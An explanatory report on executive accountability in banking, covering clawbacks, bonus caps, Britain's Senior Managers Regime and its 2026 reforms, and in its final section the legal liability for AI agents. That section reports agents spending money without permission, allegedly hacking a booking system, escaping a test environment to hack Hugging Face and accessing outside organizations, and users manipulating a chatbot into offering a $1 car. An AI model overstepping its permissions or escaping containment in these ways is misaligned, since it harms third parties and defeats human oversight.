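Companies can also write broader clawbacks into employment contracts, but Logue and colleagues report that companies rarely use them, partly because they want to attract and keep executives. In 2023, the Justice Department began a pilot program that offers companies lower fines if they recover pay from wrongdoers. To qualify, a company has to show that it actually uses its clawback policy.

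Several studies cited by Logue and colleagues link clawback policies to lower risk, and stricter policies to better risk management. However, many of the companies adopted these policies voluntarily. A cautious board is more likely to adopt a clawback and also more likely to avoid trouble without one, so these links are weak evidence that clawbacks work.

### Whether pay rules make bankers more careful

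Bank of England researchers tested bonus rules in a laboratory, where they could assign different rules to different people. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports that a bonus that grew with investment returns but carried no penalty for losses encouraged people to take risks. Malus and a bonus cap each reduced risk-taking.

In a second experiment, by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, 253 participants invested on behalf of an imaginary bank. Malus and a cap again reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended on a participant's own results. When participants had to beat their peers to earn a bonus, they took more risk, and both rules became much less effective. They took less risk if the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

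This is good evidence that the form of a bonus affects risk-taking in a game. It is weaker evidence about misconduct at banks, because the choices were lawful and the participants were university students, as Jones reported. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) warns that a cap could discourage bankers from searching carefully for good projects, which might make banks riskier.

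Evidence from real banks is mixed. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined Britain's first set of pay rules, which introduced deferral in 2010. Banks' contribution to the risk of a system-wide crisis rose afterwards, but by less than that of other British companies. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deregulating Banker Pay* that this result disappears when the comparison is with banks in the EU or the United States. Those banks also faced new regulations at the time, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the British rules.

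### Ways around the rules

The European Union's bonus cap, which took effect in 2014, limited risk-takers' bonuses to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. It didn't limit total pay, so a bank could comply by raising salaries. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) reviews research by Colonnello and colleagues, who found that banks raised the salaries of executives whose bonuses had been above the cap, leaving their total pay unchanged.

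Sakalauskaite and Harris found the same pattern among a wider group of staff at six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. When someone's bonus went above 175% of fixed pay, their fixed pay grew about 5% more the next year than for similar colleagues further from the limit, and their total pay grew no more slowly. Banks mostly raised fixed pay through allowances attached to a job, which they can withdraw when the person changes roles. Only about 4% of the risk-takers were this close to the limit, so the effect on the banks' costs was probably small.

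The cap also weakened clawback. Suppose a banker earns £1m in fixed pay and a £2.4m bonus, of which the bank defers 60%. The bank can cancel up to £1.44m. If it complies with a 100% cap by paying £1.7m in fixed pay and a £1.7m bonus, the banker's total pay stays the same, but the amount the bank can cancel falls by £420,000 to £1.02m.

Britain abolished the cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023. De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with EU banks, which still had a cap. Relative to the EU banks, total pay for top managers rose by about 19%, with variable pay up 32% and fixed pay down 15%. The British banks' risk of default didn't clearly increase, but they borrowed more, and their share prices became more sensitive to the wider market. The government announced the plan during turmoil in British markets in 2022, which may have affected some of these results. There are also only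 two years of pay data since the change. Still, bankers now have more pay that their employers could take back, although regulators have shortened the time in which employers can cancel it.

Longer deferral also makes pay worth less to the banker. If a banker discounts future money at 8% a year, £600,000 due in seven years is worth about £350,000 today. The bank may have to offer more to make up for the wait. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that after British regulators lengthened deferral for some staff in 2016, those people's total pay rose more than their colleagues'. Promotions or new legal responsibilities could explain part of the increase, though the increase also appeared among staff outside the Senior Managers Regime.

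Higher pay doesn't necessarily defeat the purpose of deferral, because the banker still loses the unpaid bonus if misconduct comes to light, but shareholders bear some of the cost. Banks can weaken the rule more directly by deferring a smaller part of the bonus. They had been deferring more than the law required, by about 5% of bonuses on average, and this extra amount nearly halved for the affected staff.

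Clawback can fail even if the bank enforces it every time. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka describe a model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka in which a bank restores the incentive to gamble by making bonuses rise faster as profits grow. Suppose a banker can choose a safe investment that earns £10m or a gamble that is equally likely to earn £30m or lose £20m. The bonus is 1% of any profit, and the clawback recovers 1% of any loss from earlier bonuses.

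| Pay rule | Expected pay from the safe investment | Expected pay from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Bonus and clawback | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| Clawback, with a 3% bonus on profit above £10m | £100,000 | £250,000 |

The clawback makes the safe investment more attractive until the bank changes the bonus. A bank might want to do this if others would bear most of a loss. The gamble earns £5m on average, but it is worth £12.5m to shareholders if they would lose only £5m of the £20m and the government or creditors would bear the rest. Regulators therefore have to look at how a bank calculates bonuses as well as whether it can recover them. Guerdon Associates' *Remuneration deferral requirements not the most effective tool* (2021) summarizes another theoretical model in which mandatory deferral had mixed effects on risk-taking.

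### A penalty for negligent bankers

Logue and colleagues propose a penalty that doesn't depend on the bank's willingness to recover pay. Their main example is Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Executives could owe the penalty if their bank failed or needed an emergency rescue because of its own problems. Ordinary borrowing from the central bank wouldn't trigger the penalty, nor would government support offered to all banks.

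The regulator would then have to prove that the executive had been negligent and that the negligence had substantially increased the risk of collapse. It wouldn't have to prove that the bank would otherwise have survived, which would be very hard to prove when many people's decisions contributed to the failure.

Logue and colleagues propose that executives owe five years of total pay, including shares and benefits, or three times that for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. An executive who earned $3m a year would owe $15m, or $45m in the worst cases. Former executives could owe it too, so they couldn't escape it by resigning before the collapse. The proposal uses five years because that is roughly the length of a business cycle, but Logue and colleagues call the figure a placeholder until research finds a better one.

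Logue and colleagues prefer negligence to strict liability partly because no executive could pay for a banking crisis. As in Shavell's model of firms with too few assets, a rule that excuses people who take care can still give them enough reason to do so. They also prefer a civil penalty to prison, because they don't want to make bad management a crime and because senior executives delegate so much that the same person rarely both carries out a crime and has the required intent.

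Executives also couldn't insure against the penalty. At present, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can sue executives of failed banks for gross negligence, and since 2008 it has reached nearly 1,000 settlements with executives and other professionals. But Logue and colleagues argue that the FDIC pursues these cases only when the executives' insurance will pay. This helps the FDIC recover money, but it gives executives little reason to be careful.

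The proposal would reach managers at small banks, whom pay in shares would often miss because few of those banks have publicly traded shares. But it is designed for banks that collapse, so the executives of a profitable bank that mis-sold insurance to millions of people would owe nothing.

### Whether good managers would refuse the job

The main objection is that capable people won't run banks if one bad decision can cost them five years' pay. This is another reason Logue and colleagues prefer a negligence rule, which lets executives avoid the penalty by taking care. If the penalty still deters too many people from the job, they would reduce it rather than allow insurance, because executives' decisions change more when they pay a smaller penalty themselves than when an insurer pays a larger one.

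Their reply depends on how often courts would wrongly make careful executives pay. Suppose a careful executive who earns $3m a year sees a 0.2% chance each year of wrongly having to pay $15m. The expected annual cost is $30,000, or 1% of pay, and the bank could easily cover it with a raise. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is $750,000, or a quarter of pay, and many people would look for a different job.

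Courts would judge these decisions after a collapse, when the risks look more obvious than they did before. Jennifer Arlen, Kraakman's co-author, worries that a negligence standard would make managers too cautious. She would instead hold directors liable for acting in bad faith, including by failing to gather information about compliance. Logue and colleagues answer that they have clear failures in mind, such as Silicon Valley Bank, which removed its protection against rising interest rates while rates were rising and relied on uninsured depositors from a single industry. Few other banks combined such risks, so a court could compare an executive's decisions with normal practice. This argument is convincing for Silicon Valley Bank, but harder cases would test whether courts can tell a negligent risk from a reasonable one that went badly.

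There is little direct evidence on whether managers would leave. Colonnello and colleagues found that the EU bonus cap didn't stop banks from keeping their best executives, but the cap left total pay intact, so it gave them little reason to go. Kleymenova and Tuna found that after the 2010 rules, chief executives left British banks voluntarily at a higher rate than they left other British companies. This gives the objection some support, though we can't tell from the departure rate whether the banks lost good managers or reckless ones.

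New England's banks found presidents despite double liability, but many of these men were factory owners who wanted a bank to lend to their own businesses. A professional manager has less to gain from accepting the risk. In *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?* (Waikar, 2018), Koudijs says that finding the right amount of liability is "a tricky problem". His study compares two levels of liability in the 1870s, so it can't show how large a penalty a modern executive would accept.

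## Making named managers answerable

Britain already has a milder version of the negligence penalty that Logue and colleagues propose. Since March 2016, its regulators have been able to fine or ban a senior bank manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, even if the bank has not collapsed.

The Senior Managers Regime mainly addresses the difficulty of proving which executive was responsible for a failure. Decisions in a large bank pass through committees, so after a scandal each executive can plausibly say that someone else was in charge. The regime requires the bank to settle who is in charge of what before anything goes wrong.

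### How the regime works

Before a British bank can appoint a chief executive or head of risk, it has to check that the candidate is "fit and proper" and then get the regulators' approval. The median approval took 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 and 28 days a year later, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists the parts of the business they answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how the statements fit together, so that regulators can see whether any part of the business has no manager answering for it.

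*Certification* covers staff who rank below the senior managers but could still do significant harm to the bank or its customers. The bank vets these people itself and must repeat the check every year. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that basic conduct rules also apply to most other employees. Firms must train staff in these rules and tell regulators when they discipline someone for breaking them.

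The regime first covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions. It expanded to 546 insurers in December 2018 and to about 48,000 other financial firms a year later, according to the FCA (2020).

Parliament also created a criminal offense in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if the manager knew of the risk and fell far below the expected standard. Prosecutors would have to prove that the decision caused the failure, a difficulty that Logue and colleagues designed their proposal to avoid. The offense also can't apply to mis-selling at a bank that survives. None of the leading cases under the regime has involved the offense.

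### What counts as reasonable steps

Regulators can pursue a senior manager in two ways. Under the *duty of responsibility*, they have to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. Regulators can also use the conduct rules for senior managers, under which managers must take reasonable steps to keep their area under control and must tell regulators anything the regulators would expect to know.

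Suppose a bank's head of personal lending is responsible for branches that sell loans. She has an independent team check a sample of sales every month, reads the results, and retrains or removes the worst branch managers. If some branches mis-sell loans anyway, the bank owes redress, but she has probably done enough. She probably hasn't if the monthly checks showed that 8% of sales were improper and she did nothing for a year. The PRA also considers how long a manager had been in the job and how much time there was to act, so a new manager would have more of an excuse.

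This is a negligence standard, like the one Logue and colleagues propose, but it is vague, and managers have had few cases to learn from. One concerned Carlos Abarca, chief information officer at TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined him £81,620 in 2023 for relying on the supplier's assurances without checking them well enough. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* describes the case as mainly about internal reporting and verifying what others have confirmed.

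In the other, the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808. Wyelands had broken the rules on large exposures, which limit how much a bank can have at stake with one borrower or group of connected borrowers, and had failed to keep proper records. JD Supra reports that Hunter hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the business was under effective control and complied with the rules.

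The PRA had decided not to fine Wyelands because the bank was winding down and short of money, but Hunter still had to pay a fine. Personal liability can therefore reach managers of firms that can't pay fines themselves, although a fine of this size wouldn't worry an executive with a large bonus at stake.

### The Australian version

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime in mid-2018. As in Britain, banks had to assign specific responsibilities to senior executives and directors, known in law as *accountable persons*. But Australian regulators couldn't fine these people. They could disqualify them, and the bank had to reduce the deferred pay of anyone who failed in their duties. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced these rules for banks in March 2024 and extended them to insurers and pension funds a year later.

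*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) explains that the Australian regime relied mainly on boards of directors to hold executives to account. Westpac's chief executive and chairman both left when a money-laundering scandal broke at the bank in late 2019, although the regulator had not brought any case under the regime. It still had not done so by February 2021, and some people worried that the law would be hard to enforce.

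### What managers say has changed

Much of the evidence on how such a regime affects managers comes from Australia. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) draws on a survey and 41 interviews with accountable persons and the people who reported to them, at 15 organizations. Executives felt more accountable under the regime, which led them to manage risks more proactively and diligently.

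In psychological terms, the executives did more slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking. If so, the regime addresses a weakness of corporate fines, which probably have little influence on the quick, shared decisions that Arlen and Kornhauser describe. An executive who is personally answerable for a business area has a reason to stop and think, and can't share the blame as easily.

The interviews support this to some extent. Canestrari-Soh reports that committees had less groupthink because people knew individuals would have to answer for the result. Senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more, and directors found it easier to tell who was responsible when something went wrong. The most common complaint was about the paperwork needed to document reasonable steps.

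This evidence is hard to weigh because the interviewees were describing their own diligence, and a manager who has spent two years documenting it is unlikely to say nothing improved. The regime also began during a series of scandals and a Royal Commission, which would have made bankers more careful anyway. After the Westpac scandal, for example, other banks reviewed their money-laundering controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh thinks the regime amplified such reactions because executives knew they could be next. That is plausible, but the interviews can't separate fear of the regime from fear of the scandal.

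The benefits were also larger at banks that had adopted the rules enthusiastically. Those banks may have benefited more because they tried harder, or they may have been better run from the start.

British research has similar limits. The trade body UK Finance surveyed 60 managers in 2019, and the legal scholars Hickman and Brener relied on interviews. The PRA, one of the bodies that run the regime, is reporting opinion when it says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer and sounder. All of this evidence concerns attitudes and procedures, and most of it comes from the people being regulated. It is good evidence that managers noticed the regime and changed how they work, but none of these studies measured whether customers suffered less misconduct.

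Managers also disagree about whether the rules drive good people away, which is the main objection to the penalty for negligent bankers. Canestrari-Soh found little evidence that Australian banks had trouble recruiting or keeping executives, or that the rules caused excessive stress. But several firms told HM Treasury that British accountability rules put off candidates from abroad, especially Americans. Those firms were responding to a consultation on loosening the rules, so they had a reason to emphasize the drawbacks. The British rules might also deter candidates more than the Australian rules do, because they allow personal fines.

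### How a study could measure misconduct

Britain applied the regime to banks first, which offers a chance to test its effect. Senior managers at banks came under the new rules in March 2016, but those at firms supervised only by the FCA stayed under an older, weaker system until December 2019. Some of these firms sell the same products as banks, such as personal loans. A researcher could take complaints that the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld, sort them by date of sale, and compare those against banks with those against these other firms.

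Suppose banks had 20 upheld complaints per 10,000 loans made in 2013–15 and 12 per 10,000 made in 2016–19, while the other lenders went from 24 to 21. The banks' rate would have fallen by 8 and the other lenders' by 3, so the difference-in-differences estimate would be a reduction of 5 upheld complaints per 10,000 loans.

Sorting by sale date would avoid the problem that kept the National Audit Office from determining whether mis-selling had fallen. The comparison would still be imperfect because banks were also paying large amounts of PPI compensation and had other new rules to follow in those years. The other lenders may have started to prepare before December 2019, which would make the regime's effect look smaller than it was.

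### Who has been caught

The FCA had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers by September 2020. Even if all of them had concerned banks, building societies or credit unions, that would be less than one investigation a year for every 100 of these firms. *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR* (Jones, 2020) reports that 11 of the 34 had closed without action and one had led to a fine.

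The pace picked up slightly and then collapsed. These are the figures that the FCA gave for 2022 to 2024, the last of which run only to October, according to HSF Kramer (2024):

| | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024 | 1 | 16 |

Of the 32 investigations that closed, 28 ended with no formal action and two with a fine or public censure. In the remaining two, the FCA dropped the possible breaches of the regime partway through. None of the 32 led to a ban.

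Counts of penalties vary a little, probably because some include only breaches of the conduct rules and others include any penalty on a senior manager. JD Supra describes the Hunter case as only the third successful action by either regulator for breaking the conduct rules. With one more in 2025, there have been at least four fines, on three people:

| Manager | Subject of the case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
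| Jes Staley, Barclays | Response to a whistleblower's letter | £642,430 (2018) |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | Oversight of a supplier | £81,620 (2023) |
| Iain Hunter, Wyelands | Large exposures and record-keeping | £118,808 |
| Jes Staley, Barclays | Misleading letter to the FCA | £1.1m and a ban (2025) |

Staley's second case is the best known. In 2019, as chief executive of Barclays, he approved a letter telling the FCA that he hadn't been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had cut off contact well before joining the bank. But in emails, he had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends, and the two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. The Upper Tribunal upheld his ban in June 2025. It cut the proposed fine from £1.8m to £1.1m because Barclays had meanwhile denied him deferred shares, the FCA (2025) reported.

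The case fits Becker's theory closely. The tribunal found that Staley had a clear motive to play down the relationship, and that when he described it to Barclays, he had no reason to expect the emails to reveal the full story. Therese Chambers, the FCA's joint head of enforcement, called it a "calculated risk". Staley had paid a fine under the same regime a year before the letter, so specific deterrence failed. His is the one case where we can follow the same manager from one penalty to the next.

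The Staley case is little help in understanding reasonable steps, because the rules he broke, as listed by Mishcon de Reya, concern integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure. The case of Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the small bank BancTrust, is still in dispute and also concerns disclosure. The FCA decided that he had failed to tell it things it needed to know, and he took the decision to the Upper Tribunal, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*.

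Regulators have mostly punished chief executives for what they told or didn't tell the authorities, or for their treatment of a whistleblower. Concealment is easier to prove than carelessness, because investigators can compare a misleading letter with an email. The regime was meant to make managers answerable for what happens in their part of the business, but regulators had won only two such cases by the time of Hunter's fine.

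### Whether the threat works or is empty

A low number of fines could mean that the threat of punishment makes managers careful, so there are few breaches to punish. It could also mean that regulators can't prove their cases.

Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that regulators consider the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) more successful as a deterrent than as a source of the significant cases people had expected when it began. *The SMCR, five years on* (Rundle, 2021) found that the type of case the regime's designers had in mind had yet to appear, but that many senior managers found their clearer responsibilities "a sobering incentive" to prevent breaches.

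In theory, the threat looks weak. In the earlier example, a personal fine had to be about £7.9m to cancel out an executive's £1m bonus, given a 20% chance of paying it and a six-year delay. Suppose instead that 20% is the chance of an investigation, and that 2 in every 30 investigations lead to a penalty. The chance of a penalty then falls to 1.3%, and the fine would have to be about £119m, a thousand times what Hunter paid.

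This calculation is too harsh, for two reasons. Some of the managers the FCA investigated had presumably done nothing wrong, so a guilty one would face worse odds than 2 in 30. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted to a parliamentary committee that it had been investigating "pretty much every case that comes in the door", HSF Kramer reports. The fine is also a smaller threat to a manager than a ban, which can end a career, or an investigation, which can stall one. FCA investigations that closed in 2023–24 had lasted 42 months on average, according to HSF Kramer (2025), and few banks will promote someone who has been under investigation for that long.

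Relying on long investigations as a deterrent is a problem because careful and careless managers suffer them alike. A negligence rule works because taking care keeps you safe. If 28 out of 30 investigations end without action but each one seriously damages a career, it is sensible for managers to avoid anything that might attract attention, or to keep very detailed records. The Australian complaints about paperwork suggest that some managers are keeping such records. This may be useful if someone has to check sales to write the records, but not if a lawyer can write them afterwards.

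Car loans are a better test of the regime than the number of fines. Banks had been under it for almost five years when the FCA banned discretionary commission in January 2021. All that time, banks that offered such loans had to have a senior manager who answered for that business, yet lenders kept the practice until the ban. These managers may have thought it was lawful, and the gap in interest rates had been narrowing. But the case is evidence that naming a manager isn't enough to stop a profitable practice that treats customers unfairly.

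The interviews and the enforcement figures are easier to reconcile if we consider when people formed their views. In the early years, nobody knew how often regulators would punish managers, so a cautious executive could reasonably have feared that they would do so often. Canestrari-Soh interviewed Australian bankers before there had been any cases, and warned that the effect might fade as memories of the scandals did. British managers now have ten years of enforcement results to look at. The threat probably changed how managers worked at first, but I would not assume it still affects them as much.

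The FCA may yet restore some of it. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wants no more than a third of cases to end without action. Based on figures from Linklaters, the share of FCA investigations of all kinds that closed without action fell from 58% in 2024–25 to 44% in 2025–26. If the FCA opened fewer investigations and more of them led to a penalty, it would warn careless managers more clearly and investigate fewer careful ones.

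### What the 2026 reforms keep

The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms without weakening individual accountability. They made the first changes in April 2026, mostly to procedures. For example, someone could previously fill an unexpected vacancy without approval for up to 12 weeks, and the regulators had to decide on a permanent application within that time. Now the bank only has to apply within the 12 weeks. In return, the conduct rules for senior managers apply to the stand-in. Criminal record checks also stay valid for six months instead of three (FCA, 2026).

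The second phase goes much further, and part of it needs a new law. The Financial Services and Markets Bill had its first reading in May 2026, and regulators published their own proposals on October 22. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) gives the main points:

- Formal certification would end, though firms would still have to check that these staff were competent and suitable.
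- For some senior roles, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval.
- For most junior staff, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal.

The duty of responsibility and the conduct rules would still apply to senior managers, including those the regulators hadn't approved in advance. HM Treasury also plans to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the law and let regulators set their own. The consultation closes on January 22, 2027, and the FCA hopes to bring in the changes in the second half of that year.

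Under the reforms, regulators would do less to stop unsuitable people from getting senior manager jobs (ex ante control) and would depend more on punishing them afterwards (ex post deterrence), which they have rarely managed to do. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that "bad apples" could get in if firms can notify regulators of appointments instead of seeking prior approval. HM Treasury replies that regulators could still intervene after an appointment and could require particular firms to seek approval first.

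Some of the requirements that would be removed probably did little. Firms told HM Treasury that annual certification meant thousands of repeated assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. A minority of respondents disagreed, arguing that certification spread a sense of responsibility below the top managers. But the claim that certification achieves nothing, like the claim that the regime works, rests on the opinions of people who have to comply with it.

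The FCA expects the second phase to save firms £229.9m a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, so the full cost is roughly £434m a year. Firms paid about £38bn in PPI compensation, so the regime at its present cost would need to prevent one scandal of that size about every 88 years to pay for itself. This comparison overstates the regime's benefit, because most of the £38bn was customers' own money being returned to them. It still suggests that even a small effect on misconduct could justify the expense, and that the effect would be worth measuring before cutting the regime's cost in half.

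## What a deployer of autonomous AI can be made to pay

A British bank that hands part of its business to an AI agent still has a senior manager who answers for it. Most firms outside finance have no equivalent, so someone harmed by an agent has to rely on general law. The agent can't owe anything, because it isn't a legal person and has no money. The claim has to be against the *developer*, which builds the model, or the *deployer*, which puts it to use, and the law treats the two differently.

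Suppose a bank in Ireland offers an AI agent that finds customers cheaper home insurance and switches them without asking them to approve each step. It cancels 2,000 old policies a week before the new ones start. During that week, one customer has a kitchen fire and has to pay €40,000 for repairs.

### Claims by the deployer's customers

The customer's easiest claim is against the bank. Irish consumer law, like British law, requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and leaving a customer uninsured for a week probably fails that test. The customer doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the model.

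A deployer usually can't escape liability by blaming the software. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline then refused to pay it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether or not it came from a chatbot.

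Contracts that a firm's agents make can also bind the firm. Under agency law, an employee with authority to buy supplies can commit the employer to paying for them. Software isn't an agent in this sense, but most American states have a statute that lets "electronic agents" form contracts even if nobody reviewed what they did. A firm whose software orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100 may therefore have to pay for all 1,000.

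The other party to a deal can't take advantage of an obvious mistake, though. In 2023, users manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering a $70,000 car for $1 and calling the deal legally binding. A court probably wouldn't enforce a sale like that.

People who use agents for their own affairs can also pay. Haykel reports that OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

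### Proving that someone was careless

A person or company that has no contract with a firm usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the firm owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused harm as a result. A deployer might be negligent if it gave an agent access it didn't need, or ignored earlier errors. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists testing, release, monitoring and safeguards as areas where a claimant could look for carelessness by a developer.

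Negligence is hard to prove while nobody has settled what reasonable care involves. OpenAI had built safeguards to stop its Operator agent from buying things without permission, but they failed. A court could decide that the company had been careless, or that it had done what a sensible developer could at the time. AI firms also hold the test results and activity logs that would help a court decide.

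Some cases need less evidence to establish fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. That inference works when the result is plainly wrong, but it would help much less if an agent made an investment that lost money, because careful investors lose money too.

Criminal law has a bigger gap. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A user who only wanted a place in the class didn't intend a break-in, and neither did the developer. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did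 it, "and yet no one could be liable".

### Proving that the agent made the difference

Even a claimant who proves carelessness must show that it caused the harm. Say a hospital carelessly replaces its triage nurses with an untested agent. The nurses would have missed 400 out of 100,000 urgent patients. The agent misses those 400 and another 200.

Nobody can tell which patients are the extra 200. Each of the 600 has a one-in-three chance of being one of them, and courts normally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. All 600 could therefore lose, even though the hospital's decision harmed 200 people. If the agent missed 1,000 patients instead, the decision would have harmed 600 of them. Each patient would then have a 60% chance of being among those harmed, and all 1,000 could win.

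Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts already deal with this problem in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. Some American courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance. If each of the 600 patients received a third of full compensation, the hospital would pay the equivalent of 200 full awards, which matches the harm it did. Herbosch concludes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs adjusting for AI agents but not replacing. The argument is persuasive for countable errors, but a court would first need reliable error rates for the agent and for the people it replaced.

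The European Commission once planned to make such claims easier against both deployers and developers. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the harm.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. It defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). In the European Parliament in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the center-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act mainly provides for fines, which don't compensate anyone.

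### Product liability without fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which updates rules from 1985, treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care, and it can't use a contract term to avoid paying the victim.

The directive mostly targets developers. But ActuIA points out that a firm selling an agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built the model. So does a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A business that only uses someone else's agent does not count as a manufacturer.

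Under the directive, victims can claim for injury, psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use for work, but not for purely financial loss. The agent left the Irish customer without insurance for the house fire but didn't start the fire. The customer's loss from the agent's mistake was therefore financial, and the directive wouldn't help even if the bank had put its own brand on the agent. If an agent controlling the heating had started the fire, the firm that sold the agent would owe compensation.

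The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can presume a defect or a causal link when it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. People injured by a defective agent therefore get much of the help with proof that the withdrawn directive would have given to people harmed by a careless deployer.

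EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products put on the market after that date. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian guide for small software businesses. Until Austria passes a law, a victim there will probably have to rely on the older rules, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties.

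American law is less settled. Haykel reports that courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability, though this may be changing. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims that a chatbot app was a defective product.

If AI counts as a product, liability depends on the type of defect. Under American law, a maker is strictly liable for a *manufacturing defect*, where an item departs from its intended design. For a *design defect*, the claimant often has to show that a safer design was available. Herbosch argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would not have to show this.

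### Duties and fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance and lets authorities fine firms that break them, even if no harm has occurred. Since August 2026, firms have had to tell people in certain situations that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content.

Most of the duties on deployers apply only to *high-risk* uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The EU has delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). An agent that books travel or switches insurance will often fall outside the high-risk categories.

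Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems could face the same maximum once those duties apply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

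The table shows how these limits change with a developer's yearly revenue, in euros for the EU and dollars for New York.

| Revenue | Maximum EU fine | Share of revenue | Maximum first RAISE fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300m | €15m | 5% | Not covered | – |
| 1bn | €30m | 3% | $1m | 0.1% |
| 10bn | €300m | 3% | $1m | 0.01% |
| 50bn | €1.5bn | 3% | $1m | 0.002% |

The maximum EU fine is 3% of revenue, so it grows with the firm. That is more than five times the average of 0.55% of revenue that Lund and Sarin found repeat corporate offenders paid in the United States, though regulators seldom impose the maximum. The RAISE fine has a fixed maximum, which is trivial for the largest developers. Neither maximum limits what a court could award to people who have been harmed.

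### The first tests

The European Commission may soon test whether it can fine a company over an AI agent that escapes during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three other organizations.

According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked about outside evaluation, how the companies monitor use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

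Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

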